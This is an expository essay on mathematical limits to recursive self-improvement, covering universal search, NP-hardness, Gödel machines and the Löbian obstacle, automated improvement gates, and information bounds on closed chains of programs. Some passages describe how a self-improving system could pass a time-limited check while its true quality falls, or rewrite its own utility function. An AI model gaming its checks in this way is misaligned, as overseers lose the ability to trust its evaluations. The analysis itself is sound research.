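The term with d can be a problem too. For some programs, nobody knows a good time limit that is quick to calculate, and the only way to find out how long they take is to run them. The guarantee then becomes (5 + d) times the program's running time, where d is 40 × 2^k and k is the combined length in bits of the program and its time limit. This factor is again as bad as Levin's. Hutter also says the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. "Design a better AI researcher" is one of these unless someone defines "better" exactly.

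Hutter thinks the constants could be reduced. M can save the results of task A, so it spends most of the time c only on the first input. A good theorem prover could replace the listing of all proofs. Researchers had already used forms of Levin search on some difficult machine learning problems.

AI systems can now find some algorithms and proofs that a brute-force listing would never reach in practice. For example, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model discovered, with a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. 3-SAT asks whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition has a form such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Task A searches for this sort of result, an algorithm with a proof that it is correct and fast. M would eventually find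 such a result too, but an AI system that finds one in days has an advantage that counts as a constant in asymptotic analysis.

### The argument from NP-hardness

Universal search runs within a constant factor of the best program's time, but even the best program may be very slow. Some writers argue that this would limit self-improvement, because designing better hardware and software involves problems that no program can solve quickly.

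The argument uses two classes of problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means the number of steps grows no faster than n^k for some fixed k, where n is the length of the input. NP contains the problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time. Lance Fortnow gives an example of a problem in NP in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking that 300 Facebook users are all friends with each other is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every group of 300.

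A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time program for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities, known as the traveling salesman problem, is NP-hard. So is coloring the points of a network with as few colors as possible so that linked points differ. Compiling a program involves a version of the coloring problem when choosing which values to keep in the processor's fastest memory, and laying out circuits on a chip involves problems related to the traveling salesman problem.

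If one of these steps takes 2^n operations for n components, doubling a computer's speed lets it handle only one more component in the same time. A thousandfold speedup adds about 10 components, and a millionfold speedup adds about 20. A chain could therefore double its speed every generation and still progress very slowly on the designs it needed for the next one.

In *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, Adams (2026) argues that computational hardness is a better guide to what AI can do than intuitions about "intelligence". *Many common problems are NP-hard and why that matters for AI* likewise presents ordinary NP-hard problems as ones that may remain difficult even for a superintelligence.

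### Typical cases, approximations and human limits

NP-hardness applies to programs that must solve every instance exactly. *10 quick takes about AGI* objects that results of this kind mainly describe how deterministic, fully general methods behave in the limit, and so have no practical bearing on the bounds on AI. An engineer needs a good layout for one chip, and real chips are rarely the hardest cases. Chips grew from about 2,300 transistors in Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, to 208 billion in Nvidia's B200, in 2024, even though the layout problems were NP-hard throughout. If progress had required exact solutions taking 2^n steps, it would have stopped at a few dozen components.

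Protein folding is a similar case. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is NP-hard in standard simplified models, yet DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 has predicted the structures of about 200 million proteins, many of them accurately. Natural proteins usually fold quickly in cells, so they are probably unlike the hardest cases in those models.

Still, complexity is some evidence of difficulty. In *Complexity No Bar to AI*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant points out that sorting has low complexity and is easy in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics seems to have high complexity and is hard. The participant suggests that the best guide is the difficulty of finding an approximate answer in an average case. Nobody has proved much about this kind of difficulty for most steps in designing AI systems.

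Approximation also has limits. One NP-hard problem, Max-Cut, is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A polynomial-time method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that this result makes many optimization problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than the standard technique does. Max-Cut is one of them. If P ≠ NP, no chain of polynomial-time programs can improve the 87.8% guarantee by more than a tiny margin, although later programs could do better on most of the networks people care about.

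Another reply is that human engineers face the same NP-hard problems and have still improved computers enormously, so the limit on AI systems could lie far above the human level. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that the case for a low limit leaves out constant factors, additional computing resources and the disproportionate returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. For example, a chip that is 5% more efficient than its rivals might win most of the market, even if finding the layout took a thousand times as much computing. This reply allows for a great deal of improvement but does not show that improvement could continue forever.

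### What P ≠ NP would imply

A proof that P ≠ NP would show that no program solves every instance of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, so no chain of self-improvement could produce one. But the proof might not show that these problems take exponential time. For example, a running time of n^(log₂ n) is not polynomial, but at n = 1,000 it is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^301 for 2^n. Fortnow adds that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers and neural networks work well on the problems that people care about.

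If P = NP, Levin search would already solve every NP problem in polynomial time whenever a solution exists, because solutions to these problems can be checked in polynomial time. It would still be useless in practice because of the factor of 2^l, where l is the length in bits of the program that finds the solution. The polynomial might also be too large. For example, a program that takes n^100 steps needs 10^100 steps when n is 10.

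Some versions of the argument about self-improvement relied on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It says that for some c > 0, every program for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterward. Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, it is 2 to a power proportional to

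n × (log log n) / √(log n).

This grows more slowly than 2^(cn) for every c > 0, but the advantage appears only at very large n. With base-2 logarithms and a hidden constant of 1, the algorithm saves nothing over trying all 2^n assignments at n = 65,536. The exponent falls to n/2 only when n reaches 2^256, or about 10^77. Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for the traveling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take roughly 2^n steps, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

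Other supposed limits were disproved in the same month. Bill Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) discusses the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Theorists widely believed that the exponent in its running time could not be less than 2, until Anthropic obtained an algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992. With equal constant factors, this would save about 1% of the steps on a list of a million numbers.

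Gasarch had believed in the old limit mainly because many people had tried and failed to beat it. Belief in P ≠ NP rests partly on the same kind of evidence, but Gasarch is more persuaded by the fact that a polynomial-time program for one NP-hard problem would put every problem in NP into P.

P versus NP was still open as of December 3, 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*. In late November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that concerns computations using only addition and multiplication. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that this does not settle P versus NP, because ordinary programs may be much more powerful than algebraic ones.

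Experts disagree about how soon a proof that P ≠ NP will come. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* on November 25 that he now felt a proof "is not far", after AI systems had proved a lower bound that he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but he expects no proof in his lifetime from people or machines. He says theorists have no good approach, since a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights.

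## The Gödel machine: a program that rewrites itself when it can prove a gain

Levin's and Hutter's programs search for faster programs, but their search code never changes, so they can't reduce the enormous constants it causes. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a program with no such fixed part. It can rewrite any of its own code, including the code that searches for rewrites, once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. It is named after Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a statement of arithmetic can refer to itself. The lecture text *Gödel Machine* (Serious Science) describes the design as in some sense a formal version of Good's remarks on an intelligence explosion.

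### The parts of the machine

The machine has a life of T steps. Its goal at any moment is to maximize its utility, which is usually the total reward it can expect from then until the end of its life. At the start, its software consists of:

- An initial problem solver, e(1), which deals with the outside world. Any existing method will do, even a poor one.
- A set of axioms, written in formal logic. They describe how each hardware instruction changes the memory, what computation costs, what the designers know about the environment, what the initial software is and how to calculate utility. One axiom might say that total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input reads 11.
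- A proof searcher, which tries out programs that write proofs and divides its time among them as Levin search does. These programs can extend a proof only in valid ways, such as quoting an axiom, applying a rule of inference or recording what the memory currently contains.
- A space called switchprog, which holds a candidate rewrite.

A Gödel machine can contain a full description of itself by using the same trick as programs that print their own text.

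The proof searcher looks for a "target theorem" about some moment t in the near future:

utility if switchprog takes over at t > utility if it does not.

On the right-hand side, the machine keeps running its current software, which continues searching and may adopt a different rewrite later. The theorem therefore means that switching now is better than continuing to search.

When the searcher finds such a proof, a short routine checks that t has not passed, waits until t and hands control to switchprog. The new code can overwrite the problem solver, the axioms and the proof searcher itself, but not the clock or the incoming data, which the hardware controls. It can also replace the utility function, provided the replacement is provably better according to the old one.

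Schmidhuber's example of a promising rewrite is one that doubles the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. If making the change takes a negligible part of the machine's life, it may be easy to prove that it is worthwhile. The proof only has to show that utility is higher with the change than without it, and doesn't have to calculate either value.

### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem requires that the utility function be expressible in the formal system and that the axioms be consistent. Under these conditions, whenever a proof of a target theorem triggers a rewrite, starting that rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce a different one.

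The proof takes only a few lines. The right-hand side of the target theorem includes every rewrite that the current software might adopt later. If waiting for one of those rewrites were worth more, the target theorem would be false, and the system should not be able to prove it. The machine therefore does not make a rewrite for a small gain when doing so would prevent a larger one later.

Strictly, this needs more than consistency, because consistent axioms can still be false. If the axioms overstate the chip's speed, for example, the machine could prove that a harmful rewrite is useful.

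"Globally optimal" also has a narrow meaning here. The theorem compares a rewrite with what the machine would do if it didn't make that rewrite, when it would still adopt only rewrites it could prove useful from its axioms. A much better rewrite doesn't affect the comparison if its value can't be proved or if the searcher wouldn't find the proof in time. For example, if the machine has a billion steps left and its searcher needs a trillion to find the proof for a tenfold speedup, a rewrite that gains 1% now can be globally optimal.

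The theorem also does not guarantee that any rewrite will occur. It applies only to rewrites that do occur, so it holds even for a machine that never proves a target theorem. Such a machine runs e(1) for its whole lifetime, more slowly than e(1) would run alone, because the proof search uses some of the time.

Rewrites may also stop. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which repeating one simple action as fast as possible earns the most reward. The machine may then delete its proof searcher to save time, which would end the rewrites. He expects that in many cases the machine would keep the searcher and only speed up parts of it. Even so, a machine with a life of T steps cannot rewrite itself more than T times.

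### Improvements without proofs

Schmidhuber concedes that a Gödel machine can miss useful rewrites. Any consistent formal system of this kind that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, by Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. If "this rewrite is useful" is one of those statements, the machine must ignore the rewrite, however much time it has. In some environments that can be constructed, no target theorem has a proof. Schmidhuber compares these environments with Blum's problems, whose faster programs depend on facts that no program can compute. A realistic machine also misses improvements whose proofs take too long to find.

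Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, is another possible obstacle. The theorem is that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all computable functions have that property or none do. For example, no program can decide whether any given program always returns a sorted list. Schmidhuber acknowledges that on an extreme reading, only trivial improvements would be provable. He replies that the theorem is about infinite domains, while a machine with a limited life encounters a limited number of events. Proofs about particular programs also remain possible under the theorem, such as the proof that merge sort works.

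Schmidhuber also argues that when a rewrite's usefulness can't be proved, humans can't do much either. This is less convincing, because engineers adopt most improvements after testing them, without proof. A Gödel machine can use test results too, since its axioms may include the laws of probability and its utility is an expected value. But it still has to prove that the rewrite would raise its expected utility over the rest of its life.

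Nobody seems to have built a Gödel machine that improves itself this way. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2013), Steunebrink described an implementation as "currently ongoing work". According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems no longer require proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, relies on tests.

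### Why a machine can't easily trust its successor

In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, Schmidhuber (2009) considers whether a good first rewrite could lead to a destructive later one. He answers that the first proof must already account for all later rewrites. This protects the machine but makes the first proof much harder to find.

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, argue that a Gödel machine may be unable to prove any target theorem:

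1. If the machine does not switch now, it will later adopt whatever rewrite its axioms prove useful.
2. If the axioms were contradictory, they would prove everything, including that the best possible rewrite is useful. The machine might then adopt that rewrite by luck.
3. To prove that switching now is strictly better than waiting, the machine must rule this out, which requires a proof that its axioms are consistent.
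4. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof, just as it stops M's formal system from proving M correct.

A similar problem arises when a machine considers a successor that uses the same axioms. The successor will act only on proofs, but to conclude that its actions will be good, the machine must assume that whatever the axioms prove is true. By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. Researchers call the resulting difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

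Adding the missing trust as an extra axiom makes the system inconsistent, and Fallenstein and Soares give an example of the bad decisions that follow. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that waiting is fine, because its next version will either press the button or have proved that a later version will. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses the button.

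One partial solution uses a sequence of theories. T0 is ordinary set theory, and each later theory adds an axiom that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5, and so on. After seven rewrites the agent uses T0 and can't justify another rewrite in the same way. Starting with a higher theory would allow more rewrites, but the number would always be finite and fixed in advance.

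Another solution allows an unlimited number of rewrites by using an infinite sequence of theories. Each theory proves that the next is sound, but only for statements of the form "at every time t, this checkable condition holds", such as the condition that the AI has not destroyed the world by time t. Fallenstein and Soares still consider finding a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

The obstacle may matter less for systems that don't require proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, and they sketch conditions under which such agents would preserve their own properties. However, Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system designed to avoid the obstacle had almost the same problem with the button.

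### Ever better theorem provers

*Analysis of Algorithms and Partial Algorithms* (MacFie, 2016) describes a procedure called IMPROVE that produces a sequence of theorem provers, using the latest one to look for the next. A theorem prover here is a program that halts on every statement provable in standard set theory and runs forever on the rest.

MacFie scores a prover by its average reward on random statements drawn from some fixed distribution. The reward is e^(−λc) if the prover halts after c steps, where λ sets how quickly the reward shrinks with time, and 0 if it never halts. The score therefore lies between 0 and 1.

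A subroutine, SEARCH, takes a target score x and a prover Z, and uses Z to find a prover that scores more than x. It builds the new program's text one bit at a time. If the text so far is u, SEARCH runs Z in parallel on three statements: that a suitable program begins with u followed by 0, that one begins with u followed by 1, and that u is already complete. Depending on which statement Z proves first, SEARCH appends 0, appends 1, or stops.

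IMPROVE takes all the fractions between 0 and 1 as targets. For each target above the score already guaranteed, it starts a SEARCH with the best prover so far, and it runs these searches in parallel. When one succeeds, IMPROVE prints the new prover, drops the targets that have been met and uses the new prover to start extra searches for the rest. The provers therefore help find their successors, although IMPROVE itself never changes.

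MacFie proves that if the initial prover is correct, and some prover is provably correct with a score provably above s, then the printed provers eventually score above s. A printed prover can still score lower than the one before it. For example, IMPROVE might print a prover with a guaranteed score of 0.5 and a true score of 0.7, followed by one with a guaranteed score of 0.6 and a true score of 0.65.

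The procedure avoids the need for a consistency proof because it requires only that each prover confirm the provable statements, whether or not they are true. If MacFie also required that a prover never confirm both a statement and its negation, no prover would provably qualify.

MacFie leaves open whether any prover reaches the highest possible score. If none does, then for every prover there is a better one, which he compares to Blum's speedup theorem. But on this scale, the gains in an endless chain of better provers must shrink. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a prover takes 100 steps on half the statements and never halts on the others. Its score is 0.18. Doubling its speed raises the score to 0.30, but further speedup on those statements can't raise it past 0.5.

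### No automatic gate catches every improvement

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, study self-improvement with any kind of automatic check, not only proof. Their "gate" is a program that receives the current program p and a proposed replacement q, and always finishes by approving or rejecting q. It could be a proof checker, a set of tests or an AI model that reviews code. The true quality of a program is its score J, which may be impossible to compute. They define two properties:

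- A gate is reliable, or sound, if it approves q only when J(q) > J(p).
- It is non-conservative, or complete, if it approves q whenever J(q) > J(p).

A gate can easily approve every improvement by approving everything, or avoid approving anything else by rejecting everything, but no gate can do both in general. This is true even for a very simple score J, which is 1 if a program halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program p outputs 0. The proposed program q runs the gate on the pair (p, q), then outputs 0 if the gate approves q and 1 if the gate rejects it. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that q can refer to its own text. The gate must therefore either approve a program no better than p or reject an improvement.

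Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Their second theorem covers a task that seems easier. A searcher sees a list of proposals, can read the code that generates it, and has to find one improvement if there is any. Suppose the list is q followed by endless copies of p, where q outputs 0 if the searcher chooses q and 1 otherwise. Then q is worthless if the searcher chooses it and the only improvement on the list if not.

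Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always finishes and, on any given pair, is wrong at most a third of the time. It can use only finitely many sequences of flips on that pair, so an ordinary program can try them all and take the majority decision. That program would be a perfect gate, which cannot exist. Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder to write a q on which the gate fails, but such a q still exists. The theorems assume that the gate is a program, so they do not cover human reviewers.

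*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) contains a related result about generality. An agent with limited resources cannot, in general, certify that it or its successor meets a definition of general intelligence that covers unseen tasks. The agent may still improve at the tasks it can observe.

### What bounded tests can guarantee

Both properties become possible if the score counts only what a program does in its first T steps and the list of proposals is finite. The gate can then run every candidate for T steps and compare the results. The troublesome q has to run the gate, which takes more than T steps, so q scores 0.

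The guarantee applies only to the time-limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain in which that score rises in every round while the true score falls. This is their construction for ten tasks:

| Round | Correct within the limit | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Time-limited score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
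| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow answer fast and another one wrong. The gate detects only the speedup, but an occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the new error.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing proof with statistics. A gate compares the old and new versions on fresh examples and approves the new one only if the evidence that it is better is strong enough. The k-th test has a probability of at most δ/(k(k + 1)) of approving a change that isn't an improvement. These limits add up to δ over an endless series of tests, so with δ = 5%, the chance of ever approving such a change is at most 5%. Unlike the Gödel machine, the system is not allowed to rewrite its own gate.

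The drawback is that small improvements need a lot of evidence. For one simple test, a formula from Wu and colleagues implies that about 236,000 examples are enough to give a one-percentage-point gain in accuracy a 90% chance of approval on the first test. A gain of a tenth of a point needs about 24 million. Other tests may need fewer, but with this one, halving the gain quadruples the evidence required. If a chain's gains keep shrinking, checking them could take up more and more of its time even though the improvements are real.

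### Missing improvements without running out

According to Moser and colleagues, any fixed gate that relies on sound proofs misses infinitely many improvements. A computer could go through all the proofs and list every pair of programs the gate would ever approve, but no computer can list every true improvement, because that would require confirming that some programs run forever.

Moser and colleagues say their theorems do not rule out self-improvement. A gate can miss infinitely many improvements and still approve an endless chain of them. For example, suppose a program's score is the number it prints, or 0 if it never halts. A gate that approves only changes from "print 5" to "print 6", "print 6" to "print 7" and so on would reject every program that calculates a larger number in some other way, but it would never run out of improvements to approve. The patches to Hartmanis's self-referring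 problem form another such chain, if the first program is provably correct.

If a Gödel machine adopts only programs that Hutter's algorithm M could also use, its guaranteed gains over M are limited to the same factor of five. It might still improve on M's constants, which Schmidhuber says typically slow M by far more than a factor of 10^1000. Its proof searcher could remove some of that slowdown, but the machine can't speed itself up until it finds a first useful proof.

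## Closed chains of programs: how much each generation can add

A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is an improvement. Even without that requirement, if every program in a chain printed a better successor and the chain received no data, tests or advice from outside, there would be a limit on how much information the later programs could contain that the first one didn't.

In a mailing-list message, *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a simulation of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents must work out for themselves how to become more intelligent, without outside advice or any outside test that selects the best agents. Denis (2008), in *A model of RSI*, quotes a later message in which Mahoney accepts computer-aided design of faster computers and books on how to write books as examples of RSI. Mahoney excludes evolution and human education because, in those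 cases, the agents and the system they belong to have different goals.

### Counting the information in a chain

The algorithmic complexity of a text, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because hardly any such record can be printed by a program much shorter than itself. Programs are texts, so they have a complexity too.

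Mahoney's *A Model for Recursively Self Improving Programs* applies this measure to a chain of programs. As Yampolskiy explains, a goal in Mahoney's model is a function that scores a program's output, and a program has that goal if more running time can raise its score and never lowers it. Given the input −1, each program prints its successor. The first program is recursively self-improving if this process produces an endless sequence in which each program improves on the one before.

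Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows at most in proportion to log n. The reason is that anyone can recreate that program from a short recipe:

1. Start with the first program.
2. Run the current program on −1 to get its successor.
3. Do this n − 1 times and print the result.

The recipe consists of the first program, the number n and a loop whose length is the same for every chain. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends. A chain that had produced one program per second since the Big Bang would now be at generation 4 × 10^17. Its latest program could contain only about 70 bits more than the first program and the loop, which is roughly the information in a nine-letter word.

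*Complexity and Intelligence*, an essay on this kind of argument, describes a hypothetical program that simulates the evolution of 10^44 organisms, one estimate of how many have ever lived on Earth. Identifying any one of them by its order of birth would take 147 bits. If the program picks the winner of a final competition, those bits are unnecessary, because the rules of the competition already determine the winner.

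A Turing machine can output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity than its own, so an argument Yampolskiy mentions, that it cannot, states the limit too strongly. In a reply also titled *Is there a model for RSI?*, McCabe (2008) quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, in which a machine prints a copy of itself with the model number increased by one, the copy does the same, and so on. The chain contains infinitely many different machines, but only finitely many can be as simple as the first. Some machine must therefore be the first to exceed the original's complexity, and it is also more complex than the machine that printed it. The same counting shows that among any n different programs, at least one has a complexity of about log₂ n or more. Information in an endless chain therefore grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

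De Blanc's machines don't improve at anything, but it is easy to make them fit Mahoney's definition. If program i prints i times its time limit, and the score is the number printed, the score rises with every successor, forever. Mahoney acknowledged that his definitions do not distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program that would do better with more time.

### Information is not speed

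Algorithmic complexity ignores running time. The shortest program for a text may take a trillion years to print it, so a successor program can contain almost no new information and still be impossible to produce quickly.

Chess has short rules, so a short program can search for perfect play, but the search would be impossibly slow. In 2012, researchers at Moscow State University finished computing perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces. The tables fill about 140 terabytes, but their complexity is no greater than the length of the program that generated them. A computer can look up a move in them almost instantly.

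Self-play works in a similar way but doesn't guarantee perfect play. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and random play, trained on games against itself, and within 24 hours was beating Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Training took 700,000 steps, a number that fits into 20 bits. If AlphaZero's random choices had come from a short seed, its final network would have contained only about 20 bits more information than the starting code. The rules and the training method already implied the rest of what it had learned, and training made that knowledge available in a fraction of a second per move.

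*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) gives a small example of this difference. In a list of 1,024 cells, one cell contains a 1 and the others contain 0. The list determines the position of the 1, which is 10 bits of information. Someone who has looked at none of the cells has 0 of those bits, and someone who has looked at half has 5.5 on average, but looking at more cells adds nothing to the list.

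The same point answers an argument that Yampolskiy presents as a possible proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program can't solve a problem, rewrites itself, and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the original program's work, so the original could solve the problem after all. The argument is correct if time is unlimited, but it leaves out how long the solution takes. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* observes that a machine can simulate any machine it could build, but a machine it builds may run much faster than the simulation.

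Complexity and ability can also increase separately. McCabe notes that a billion PCs probably have about the same complexity as one, although they can do far more work. Adding random bits to a program raises its complexity without making it more capable.

Mahoney's bound does limit some kinds of knowledge, both empirical and mathematical. However much it computes, a closed chain can't learn the combination of a particular lock unless the first program already implied it. A program that can tell whether any program of up to m bits will halt must have a complexity of at least m bits, minus a constant, so the nth program in a closed chain can do this only up to a size that grows like log n. *Complexity and Intelligence* replies that a real program would come nowhere near this limit, and that observing the outside world wouldn't help much, since no observation is likely to reveal which programs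 halt.

### Wang's search through a million programs

Mahoney's bound doesn't give the rate at which a chain improves. Wang (2018) studied this rate in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, using a simple model in which each program in a finite set proposes others at random, with its own fixed probabilities. A program's score is the expected number of steps to get from it to one target program, so lower is better. If a proposed program has a better score than the current one, it takes over and makes the next proposal.

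Wang's smallest example has four programs, and program 1 is the target:

| Current program | Chance of proposing 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Expected steps to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 1.33 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.67 |
| 4 | 0% | 58% | 0% | 42% | 3.06 |

Program 3 guesses blindly. If it kept control throughout, it would need four steps on average to find program 1. Handing control to program 2 when program 3 proposes it cuts the average to 2.67 steps, because program 2 is much better at proposing program 1.

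Wang then simulated sets of up to 2^20 (about a million) programs. The first program guessed blindly among all of them, and each of the others could propose only 10 to 100 randomly chosen programs. In the largest set, blind guessing alone would take about a million steps on average. With handovers, the expected number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs, so each doubling of the set added about the same number of steps. A straight-line fit of expected steps against this logarithm had an R² of 0.983, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

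However, the chain reaches the target quickly mainly because it can use a score that already contains information about how close each program is to the target. Wang computed this score in advance for every program, and acknowledges that this took longer than checking every program to find the best one. Each comparison of scores gives the chain at most one bit of information about where the target is, and picking out one program among 2^20 takes 20 bits. Wang suggests replacing the score with each program's performance on a program-design task that is easy to evaluate, but the simulations don't test this.

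The model also can't show unbounded improvement, because the set of programs is finite. The chain stops at the best program, and even if it visited every other program first, a set of 2^20 programs would allow at most 1,048,575 improvements.

### Would every chain end at the same program?

In his RSI Convergence Theory, Yampolskiy hypothesizes that such chains all end at the same program if intelligence has an upper limit. Different self-improving systems would eventually reach that limit, then shrink their code to gain more speed until they arrived at the smallest program with that level of ability. He says they would not converge if intelligence has no limit, if several equally short programs share the highest ability, or if the systems have specialized in different environments.

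Even if those conditions don't arise, it is doubtful that optimizing for speed leads to small programs. The chess tables are much larger than the program that generated them and much faster to use, and Helm and Young's functions require larger programs for greater speed. Systems that optimize for speed could therefore end up with different large programs. There is also no general method for finding the shortest program with a given behavior, so a system that reached it might never be able to confirm this.

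### Learning from one's own output

A closed chain of AI models might train each model on text that the previous one wrote. If the new model's only aim is to predict that text, Zenil and colleagues show that the best possible successor is an exact copy. Let Q be the old model's probabilities and R the new model's. The new model's average error, measured by the usual training loss, is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R),

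where H(Q) is the unpredictability of the old model's text and D(Q‖R) measures how far R is from Q. The new model can reduce only the second term, which is zero exactly when R = Q.

The copies get worse when the amount of text is limited. Suppose a model produces two outcomes with equal probability, and each generation adopts the frequencies it sees in 100 samples from the last. The chance that two random draws differ starts at 50% and falls on average by 1% of its value each generation, to about 18% after 100 generations. Eventually only one outcome survives. Zenil and colleagues stress that this calculation describes pure resampling, not the training of neural networks in general.

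A little outside data can prevent this drift, even if its share keeps shrinking. Ignoring sampling error, suppose each generation mixes its predecessor's distribution with a fixed outside distribution. If the outside shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ..., a hundredth of the original discrepancy remains after 99 generations, and the discrepancy keeps shrinking toward zero. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the discrepancy never falls below half its original size. The discrepancy shrinks to zero only if the sum of the shares is infinite, and the same test determines whether shrinking gains produce a bounded or unbounded speedup. Even when the discrepancy shrinks to zero, this chain only approaches the outside distribution and never improves on it.

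This limit doesn't apply to self-play. AlphaZero generated all its own games, but the rules decided who won, so its successors could learn to win and not only to imitate. By Mahoney's standard, the chain is closed because the rules are part of the first program. Zenil and colleagues call it open because the rules stay fixed while the player changes. They also count a program that proposes its own rewrites as open if a trusted benchmark measures the running time. They think the harder case is a system that must also improve the test it uses to judge itself, because it could become more consistent with itself without becoming more competent.

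### When a learner outgrows its data

A fixed test also has a weakness, because a system that keeps changing may learn to fit it. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) determine when a self-modifying learner is still guaranteed to learn from a limited number of examples.

They measure a learner's capacity by its VC dimension, the size of the largest set of examples it can fit no matter how each one is labeled yes or no. In one case, the learner classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 9 can fit any labels on 10 different points, even random labels, so a perfect fit to 10 points is no evidence that the learner has learned anything. A learner that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit can keep scoring better on its examples while losing any guarantee that it will do well on new ones.

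They prove that a guarantee covering every possible source of data exists if and only if all the predictors the learner could reach by modifying itself have, taken together, finite capacity. They propose accepting a change only if it improves accuracy on separate test data by a sufficient margin and keeps the learner within a capacity limit suited to the amount of data.

With high probability, every change that passes reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount, so the chain must be finite. For example, if the error starts at 30%, cannot fall below 10%, and must drop by at least one percentage point with each change, at most 20 changes can pass.

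The theorem is a worst-case result and assumes independent examples from a source that never changes. Wang and colleagues point out that neural networks often generalize much better than worst-case results predict, so a system with no guarantee may still learn well. More data also permits a higher capacity limit. The theorem concerns the number of examples, not running time. A rewrite that makes the same predictions faster leaves the capacity unchanged, so the theorem does not limit speed gains of that kind.

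### Help from outside

Few real systems are closed. McCabe remarks that the input to any real device is so complex that the limit on closed systems hardly matters. A one-megabyte file can hold eight million bits, far more than the 70 or so that a closed chain could have added since the Big Bang, though most of the file's bits may be useless.

Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, examines an older objection, the "bootstrap fallacy", which holds that no machine can improve itself without limit. The evidence was that early programs such as Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko learned well at first and then stopped making progress. Hall replies that these programs may have failed only because they were below some necessary level of ability. The scientific community seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn, and a machine with human-level intelligence could be copied to form a similar community.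 This is a reasonable argument for open chains, but scientists do experiments, so it doesn't show that a closed chain could learn without limit.

Hall also distinguishes learning ability from speed. At the pace of Moore's law, a human-level AI would run 1,000 times faster ten years after its invention, even without self-improvement. Hall expected a slow takeoff, partly because early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". That prediction has held up poorly. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026.

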